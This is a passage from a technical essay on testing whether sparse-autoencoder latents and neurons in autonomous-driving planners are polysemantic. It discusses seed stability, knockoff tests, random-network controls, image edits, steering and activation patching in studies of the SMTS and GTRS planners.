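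These results fit the earlier argument that an SAE with weak sparsity can learn any of many rotated dictionaries. If a latent responds to both braking and lane changes with one seed but not with others, weak sparsity is a plausible cause. But a latent that reappears with every seed may still be mixed. In the earlier examples with a narrow dictionary and with too small a $k$, the mixed latent gave the lowest error, so training should produce it consistently across seeds. This may also explain why the most reproducible settings have smaller $k$ than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend.

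A latent can also be unstable because the feature it represents has more than one dimension. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features with nearly every seed, but a latent for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because each SAE divided the plane differently. In GPT-2, the unstable latents also lay in a similar region of activation space across seeds. If a driving model represents changes of heading as a circle, its SAE latents could mix different turns with each seed, even though the circle stayed the same.

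### How many triggers would appear by chance?

An engineer who tests 384 latents against EgoManeuver's 22 actions checks 8,448 pairs. Even if no latent were related to any action, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 420 false links. If the tests were independent, about 116 latents would appear to respond to two or more actions.

The engineer can estimate this background by shuffling the action labels and repeating the count. Shuffling whole drives is best, because neighbouring clips resemble one another. But shuffling can't show whether a latent is linked to an action only because it tends to be active alongside another latent.

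Knockoff tests address this problem. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied one to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 movie reviews labelled positive or negative. He chose the 512 latents with the highest average activation and made an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each. The knockoffs correlate with one another as the real latents do, but they contain no information about the label beyond what the real latents provide.

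He then trained a classifier on the latents and knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its knockoff, the latent's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A latent that adds nothing to the others is equally likely to have a positive or a negative score. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones are false. The test selects latents with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

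$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

Here $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept on average. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and the test selected 129 of the 512 latents.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations goes too far, because a latent for film titles could be a good feature without indicating whether a review is positive. The guarantee on false discoveries also requires knockoffs that match the real distribution of activations. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, although SAE latents are typically zero on most inputs.

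In a driving model, separate knockoff tests for braking and lane changes could show whether a latent helps predict each action once the other latents are known. The tests would rule out some triggers that come from correlations, but they wouldn't show whether the remaining triggers share a meaning.

A different control tests whether the model's training matters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, another language model wrote an explanation and then used it to predict where the latent would be active. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the prediction scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models. In a further control, they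 replaced each word's input vector with fresh random noise, and the scores fell close to chance.

In random models, a latent tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as we would expect if they represented more abstract features. Stability also distinguishes the two cases. Gerasimov and colleagues found that few latents were stable across seeds when GPT-2 had random weights.

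An SAE trained on a driving model with random weights would probably have latents for bright sky or strong edges, and these could be active during several actions. If latents with several triggers were equally common in the random and trained models, their number would be poor evidence that training had mixed the actions. Comparing the two models is especially useful for planners that receive speed as a number. Even random layers would pass on some information about speed, so a latent could track it without the planner having learned to represent it.

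Controls that use a random network are less informative about neurons, because its neurons can also be polysemantic. Recorded activations can't show how a unit affects the planned path. Finding that out requires steering or another intervention.

### What each explanation predicts

Most explanations make the same predictions as at least one other, so a convincing case needs several tests that agree. The interaction column applies to scores taken before any ReLU or TopK step.

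| Explanation | Whole activation range | Interaction | Can the rest of the layer separate the actions? | Retrained SAEs | Null comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition or chance overlap on a neuron | Distinct groups of clips, perhaps at different strengths | Near 0 | Yes | The neuron doesn't change | Both triggers remain, but random networks can also have mixed neurons |
| Shared cause | Activation follows one property across labels | 0 or negative | Sometimes | The latent may persist or divide | A learned property should be weaker in a random network |
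| Conjunction | Active clips nearly always combine the actions | Positive | Doesn't apply, since neither action alone activates the unit | The latent may appear only in wider dictionaries | The link to the combination remains |
| Correlation in the data | One trigger disappears in clips that break the correlation | Near 0 in matched clips | Usually | Little change | A knockoff test may remove one trigger |
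| Dictionary too narrow | Triggers often occur together | Near 0 | Yes, from the original activations | Separates with more latents, but may recur with every seed | Both triggers may remain |
| Sparsity too weak | Triggers needn't occur together | Near 0 | Yes, from the original activations | Separates at smaller $k$ and often changes with the seed | Both triggers may remain |
| Sparsity too strong | Triggers often occur together | Near 0 | Yes, from the original activations | Separates at larger $k$, but may recur with every seed | Both triggers may remain |

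## What do interventions add?

In an intervention, an engineer changes one thing in a model or its input, keeps the rest fixed, and measures the result. This can distinguish between explanations that predict the same recorded activations. For a neuron that responds to both left turns and left lane changes, the engineer can edit the video, change the neuron's activation directly, or trace which earlier neurons activate it.

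| Intervention | If the neuron represents one concept | If it stores separate features |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the video | It responds to any edit that changes the concept, such as the car's rotation | It responds to separate cues for each action, such as a junction or lane markings |
| Change its activation | The planned path changes in much the same way whichever action the car is performing | The change depends on which other neurons are active |
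| Trace the paths into it | The same earlier neurons activate it in both actions | Different earlier neurons activate it in each action |

The second test works less well for SAE latents. Raising a latent's activation by $\delta$ changes the model's activation vector from $x$ to $x + \delta d$, where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction. That direction is the same whatever triggered the latent. The merged latent described earlier, with 0.85 turning and 0.53 braking, would push the planner towards both actions every time, which could look like one coherent effect.

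To show that turning and braking have been merged, an engineer would have to steer the model along two directions, one estimated from clips in which the car only turns and the other from clips in which it only brakes. If steering along each direction changes only the corresponding part of the planned path, the model can treat turning and braking separately.

### The SMTS planner and its latents

Gagvani and colleagues tried image edits and steering on SMTS, their single-camera planner. A frozen image model turns the camera image into 1,024 tokens, and a query combines them with four seconds of past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). The planner uses the query to compute 50 candidate paths for the next five seconds and picks the one with the lowest predicted error.

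The most closely analysed SAE reads the query after the last transformer block. It has 384 latents ($k = 24$) and the query has 384 neurons, so it can't confirm superposition by finding more features than neurons. It also needs two latents for any direction that the planner uses both positively and negatively, such as one for rotation to the left and one for rotation to the right, because latent activations can't be negative.

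Gagvani and colleagues looked for groups of latents active in the same scenes. They kept the 258 latents active in 0.5% to 50% of scenes and linked any two whose on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four clusters containing 161 latents in total. The table describes the 50 scenes that activate each cluster most, with speed and braking given in standard deviations from the average scene.

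| Cluster | Latents | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stopped, going straight | 64 | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| Slow left turn | 36 | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| Fast, going straight | 34 | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| Slow right turn | 27 | −1.04 | +1.12 |

The most active cluster identifies the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes, but the planner receives that instruction as an input, which makes the result less impressive. The clusters also depend on the threshold. A threshold of 0.20 puts 238 latents in a single cluster, while 0.40 produces six clusters, with the original four still recognisable.

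The name "slow left turn" describes only the cluster's top 50 scenes, so it doesn't establish that the cluster's latents are conjunctive. Cars usually turn slowly, so latents that respond to any left turn could produce the same top scenes. To distinguish the two explanations, we'd need to know how these latents respond to fast left turns and to slow driving on a straight road.

### How much depends on the image?

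Gagvani and colleagues created such combinations artificially. They ran the planner on 9,000 images, pairing each with every combination of the three route instructions and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They divided the variance of the resulting 54,000 latent vectors among the inputs.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
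| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Motion history | 24.0% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Instruction × history | 16.9% |
| Image × instruction | 7.2% |
| Image × history | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

Interactions account for about 35% of the variance. The largest is between instruction and history, so the effect of an instruction to turn left depends on whether the car is moving. Conjunctive latents would produce this pattern, but so would the TopK step. It could switch off a latent for left turns because latents for speed have higher scores.

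The shares also can't show how mixed any single latent is, because they sum the variance of all the latents. Suppose one latent varies only with the instruction and another only with the motion history. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, each latent varies equally with both inputs, but the pair's totals stay the same (ignoring the ReLU).

The analysis shows that the latents depend on what the camera sees, since the image is involved in about a third of the variance. But the exact shares depend on the inputs chosen. If the two motion histories had been more similar, motion's share would presumably have been smaller.

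### Editing the image

Gagvani and colleagues next changed objects in the image but kept the motion history and route instruction the same. A vision-language model proposed a suitable edit for each scene, and an image editor made it. From 1,000 scenes they obtained 615 edited images. The edits turned a green light red in 193 images, turned a red light green in 95, added a pedestrian in 145 and added a stop sign in 46. In one example, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop.

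Edits can separate features that occur together in recorded drives, such as red lights and queues of cars. If an edit is meant to change only the light, a latent whose activation changes must be responding to the light or to something the editor changed by accident. For example, when the editor added a stop sign to one scene, it also warped the street and deleted some parked cars.

Comparing several edits could help distinguish a latent that mixes features from one that represents a shared cause. A latent that rises for red lights, stop signs and pedestrians might store three features, or it might represent a reason to stop. In the second case, it shouldn't rise for a pedestrian on the pavement who isn't going to cross. Gagvani and colleagues count such an edit among their failures because it had no bearing on the car's path, but the edit would be a useful control. They compare each type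 of edit with braking, but they don't report how many latents respond to all three.

This method would be harder to apply to a video model like V-JEPA 2, because the editor would have to make the same change in all 16 frames. Otherwise, the model might respond to flicker between frames.

### Steering single latents

Gagvani and colleagues then raised the activation of one latent at a time:

$$z_i' = \max(0,\; z_i + \alpha s_i), \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\, 0.5,\, 1,\, 2\}.$$

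The scale $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the latent's nonzero activations, unless that value is very small. For each latent, the experiment used the 64 scenes in which it was naturally most active. It measured six properties of the planner's output: sideways displacement, curvature, braking, acceleration, the gap between the two best scores, and the spread of the candidate paths.

If $A_m$ is the size of the average change in property $m$ at $\alpha = 2$, in standard deviations, then the latent's selectivity for that property is

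$$Q_m = \frac{A_m}{\sum_{m'} A_{m'}}.$$

A latent that changed all six properties equally would have a selectivity of 0.17 for each. Latent 137, the best for braking, increases braking by 0.715 standard deviations and changes the other five properties by a combined 0.285, which gives it a selectivity of 0.715. Braking increased in all 64 scenes. Latent 326, the best for sideways displacement, has a selectivity of 0.848. These two are the best of 340 active latents, so they are not typical.

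Selectivity measures how concentrated a latent's effects are, not how many triggers it has. A latent that merges braking for lights with braking for pedestrians could have a selectivity of 1. A latent for leftward rotation represents one concept, but it would change both curvature and sideways displacement, so its selectivity might be only 0.5 for each. High selectivity for braking still makes a merger with turning less likely, because a latent that merged the two should also bend the path.

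Latent 137 belongs to the cluster for fast, straight driving, whose top scenes involve slightly less braking than average. Its cluster alone might suggest that it represents speed, but its effect would suggest braking. It could represent approaching a hazard at speed, which would fit both observations, but other explanations would too.

Using only the 64 top scenes could also miss a second trigger that activates the latent more weakly. A better test would steer the latent separately in scenes with each trigger and compare the results.

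### Where edits and steering disagree

If a latent becomes more active when a light turns red, raising it by hand should make the planner brake. Gagvani and colleagues tested this on the latents that responded most to added stop signs, added pedestrians and lights changed to red. The signs of the two effects agreed in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a straight-line relationship explains only about 3% of the variation.

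The researchers also compared the steering effects of 270 latents with their activations in unedited scenes. The sign of a latent's natural correlation with braking matched the sign of its steering effect 56.7% of the time. The signs matched only 40.3% of the time for curvature and 59.7% for sideways displacement. For sideways displacement, the correlation between the two measures was fairly high at 0.686, but it fell to 0.349 when the researchers used ranks, so the agreement probably comes from a minority of latents with large effects.

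Mixed latents could explain some of the disagreement. A latent that responds to red lights might have a decoder direction that also contains part of another feature, and that part could counteract the braking. But a latent's trigger and effect can differ even if the latent isn't mixed. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) distinguish latents that mainly track a language model's input from latents that mainly influence its output. In two versions of Gemma 2, few latents scored highly on both. Latents that tracked the input were common in early layers, and those that influenced the output were common in late ones. SMTS's latents come from the last block, so we expect more of them to influence the output, but some may still mainly track the scene.

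Steering alone can't show that a latent is monosemantic, because a latent that merges several features can also have a predictable effect. Gagvani and colleagues describe steering as a way to validate that the latents are monosemantic, but they didn't test whether latents with several triggers mix features or represent shared concepts. The study therefore doesn't support one explanation over the other.

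Their last experiment doesn't settle the matter either. They trained a small network to correct the planner's scores using the SAE's latents, which reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44%. The same network reduced it by 2.74% with the original query. The latents therefore make some information easier to use, but mixed latents could do that too.

### From latents to driving scores

Motzkus and Bernhard traced the paths out of latents in GTRS, the planner with separate scoring heads for collisions, traffic lights and other parts of the driving score. They first used attribution patching, which estimates how much latent $i$ affects head $h$ without rerunning the heads for each latent:

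$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar z_i).$$

The first factor is the head's sensitivity to the latent, and the second is the latent's distance from its average. This is an approximation because the sensitivity may change with the latent's value. For the most influential latents, Motzkus and Bernhard therefore also used activation patching, setting each latent to its average and measuring the actual change in the head's output. They kept only the links that were strong relative to the strongest link to the same head.

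To measure how specific a latent is to one head, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With $H$ heads, it is

$$g_i = 1 - \frac{2}{H-1}\sum_{k=1}^{H-1} C_k,$$

where $C_k$ is the share of the latent's total influence that goes to its $k$ least affected heads. For example, if a latent's influence on four heads divides into shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the values of $C_k$ are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and $g_i$ is 0.53. It would be 0 if the latent affected all heads equally and 1 if it affected only one.

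A latent can have a low Gini coefficient without being mixed. Motzkus and Bernhard found that a group of latents that respond to a car ahead collectively influences every scoring head. A single concept could plausibly have this effect, since a car ahead limits progress, creates a risk of collision, and may be a reason to change lane.

The latents also had a much stronger influence on the collision heads when the candidate path was likely to hit the car ahead. So even a unit that represents one concept can have different effects in different situations. The evidence for mixing is stronger if the effect varies with the trigger while the situation stays the same.

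One of these latents, number 58, also affects the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, because a close car ahead often coincides with a junction or a light. If so, latent 58 represents one concept that the planner uses as a shortcut. But the latent could respond partly to the lights themselves. Tracing the latent's outputs can't rule this out, but removing the light from the image while keeping the car could.

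Activation patching and attribution patching can also hide inconsistent effects because of how they summarise influence. Activation patching averages the size of each change and ignores its direction. Attribution patching also averages the sizes, but adds the sign of the average effect. If a latent raised a head's score by 1 in half of the scenes and lowered it by 0.9 in the other half, attribution patching would record its influence as +0.95. Opposite effects from two triggers would then look like one strong, consistent effect.

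### Suppressing three latents

Motzkus and Bernhard next set three latents to zero in every scene. They chose latent 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and latents 59 and 71 because they correlated closely with it and also affected several heads.

| Measure | SAE unchanged | Three latents at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
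| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The new overall score is also higher than the planner's 0.524 without an SAE. The three latents clearly affect which path the planner chooses, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't identify what any of them represents. The planner became more cautious, with less progress and fewer violations. A single latent that makes the planner choose more ambitious paths could have caused errors in several categories, so the broad improvement isn't evidence that the latents were mixed.

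Suppressing three other latents of similar strength would show whether the improvement is specific to the original three. Scoring lane changes and stops at lights separately would show whether suppression altered one action or several, because an average over all scenes can hide harm to a rare action.

In most models, suppressing a latent can also fail to reveal its role because other latents compensate. Ivanov and colleagues cite a study of Gemma 2 in which researchers had to remove 2,538 latents to change whether the model refused requests, and "backup" latents became active when others were suppressed. This is less of a problem in GTRS because its SAE sits directly before the scoring heads, so no layer in between can restore the missing signal.

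### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Tracing the paths into a neuron comes closest to a direct test of whether its triggers have a common cause. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, developed a method for this in ResNet image classifiers. For each of the 100 images that activate neuron $k$ most, they calculate how much each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributes:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

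where $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the two neurons' activations. They then group the images by their lists of contributions. If the images form two groups, they treat the neuron as two "virtual" neurons, one for each group. A new image belongs to whichever group has the more similar average contributions.

Suppose two neurons each respond to both left turns and left lane changes, and each receives input from three earlier neurons.

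| Earlier neuron | Mixed neuron, left turn | Mixed neuron, lane change | Rotation neuron, left turn | Rotation neuron, lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction ahead | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing lane markings | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene rotating | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two neurons have identical activations, but only the mixed neuron is activated through different paths. PURE would split the mixed neuron into a turning neuron and a lane-change neuron, but there would be no good reason to split the rotation neuron.

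In ResNet-50, PURE separated a neuron's responses to lipstick from its responses to wild boar, and another neuron's responses to printed letters from its responses to orcas. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the images in each group were, and found that PURE's groups were more coherent than groups based on the activations of the neuron's whole layer. They estimate that a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons are clearly polysemantic.

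Visual similarity between images isn't always the right standard for judging whether a neuron is polysemantic. One neuron responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, apparently because both contain triangles. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, but PURE finds that both activate the neuron through similar paths. The neuron seems to respond to a shared cause, although counting its labels would class it as polysemantic.

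Different paths into a neuron don't always mean that it represents different concepts. A neuron for "reason to brake" might receive input from one earlier neuron for red lights and another for pedestrians, and PURE would split it. The grouping step also returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if there is only one real group. Because the method starts from the images that activate the neuron most, it can miss a weaker second trigger.

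Later methods split units within the network. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces a channel that matters for two classes with one channel for each, and uses a third to subtract whatever the first two count twice, leaving the network's output unchanged. *DUNE* groups the inputs to a unit much as PURE does, divides the unit into subunits that each depend mainly on one group, and adds the subunits' activations to recover the original activation.

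Splitting a neuron exactly into subunits lets an engineer silence one subunit and check whether only one of the two actions changes. The split alone doesn't prove that the subunits are separate features, because we could also divide the inputs of a pure rotation neuron into two arbitrary groups and add the results back together.

Applying this to a transformer would take extra care because each layer adds its update to the existing activation vector, so the largest contribution to a neuron may come from the same neuron one layer earlier. An engineer would probably have to trace paths through several layers to find where the triggers separate.

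### Steering robots

Researchers have also steered vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports steering two such models, in simulation and on a physical robot arm, using directions associated with how fast and which way the robot moves. These directions came from the models' feedforward layers, not from an SAE.

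In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on similar policies. Some latents responded to general events such as grasping, and steering them produced matching behaviour across different tasks and scenes. Gagvani and colleagues based their own SAE on the design of these SAEs.

Most latents were not general, however. In one layer of the policy π0.5, trained on the small LIBERO dataset, a classifier labelled only 32 of 2,044 active latents as general and the rest as memorised, meaning tied to particular training episodes. On DROID, a larger and more varied dataset, 104 of 2,046 were general. Swann and colleagues stress that a latent is not guaranteed to represent a single concept. They check this with examples, steering and retraining from different random seeds.

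Memorisation can also make a latent respond to unrelated actions. A latent tied to one episode might stay active while a robot reaches for a cup, grips it and puts it down. In a driving model, a latent that activates on one recorded street could respond to braking and to a lane change only because the car did both there. An engineer could check for this by counting how many separate drives activate the latent for each action.

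### Pushing activations too far

A common objection to steering is that it can push activations outside their normal range, where the model's behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally works. For example, when Arad and colleagues steered a language model with a latent for hair, it wrote a sensible sentence about a girl's hair at moderate strength but only repeated the word "hair" at high strength.

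Strong steering can also change how many actions a unit seems to control. In the six-action code, raising neuron 1 to its normal value of 1 changes no readout if the other neurons are off. Raising it to 2 turns on the readouts for braking, left turns and left lane changes together, which no single action would do.

The objection applies to SMTS because Gagvani and colleagues raised each latent in the scenes where it was already most active. Suppose a latent is active in 10% of their 106,360 validation scenes and its activations in those scenes follow a bell curve. Its top 64 activations would then range from about 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations above its average when active. At $\alpha = 2$, all 64 would exceed 4.5 standard deviations, which is higher than the planner normally produces. At $\alpha = 0.5$, nearly all would stay within the normal range.

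Latent 137's effect of 0.715 was measured at $\alpha = 2$, so it may be a poor measure of the latent's normal influence. The direction of the effect is more reliable. Braking rose fairly steadily with steering strength (average rank correlation 0.94), so weaker steering probably increased braking too.

Suppressing a latent can also produce unnatural activations, though the problem is milder. Latents in a TopK SAE are often zero, so setting one to zero gives it a normal value, but the resulting combination of latents may never occur. Replacing a latent with its average can be less natural. A latent that is 1 in 10% of scenes and 0 in the rest has an average of 0.1, a value it never takes.

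A safer approach is to copy the unit's activation from one real clip into another, as Engels and colleagues did with days of the week. Suppose a unit responds to both braking and lane changes. If its activation is the same in a braking clip and a lane-change clip, copying either value into a third clip will have exactly the same effect. An engineer would therefore also have to copy the activations of related units, such as other neurons that distinguish the two actions. If the planner then brakes in one case and changes lane in the other, the group of units carries information about the action that the single unit's activation doesn't.
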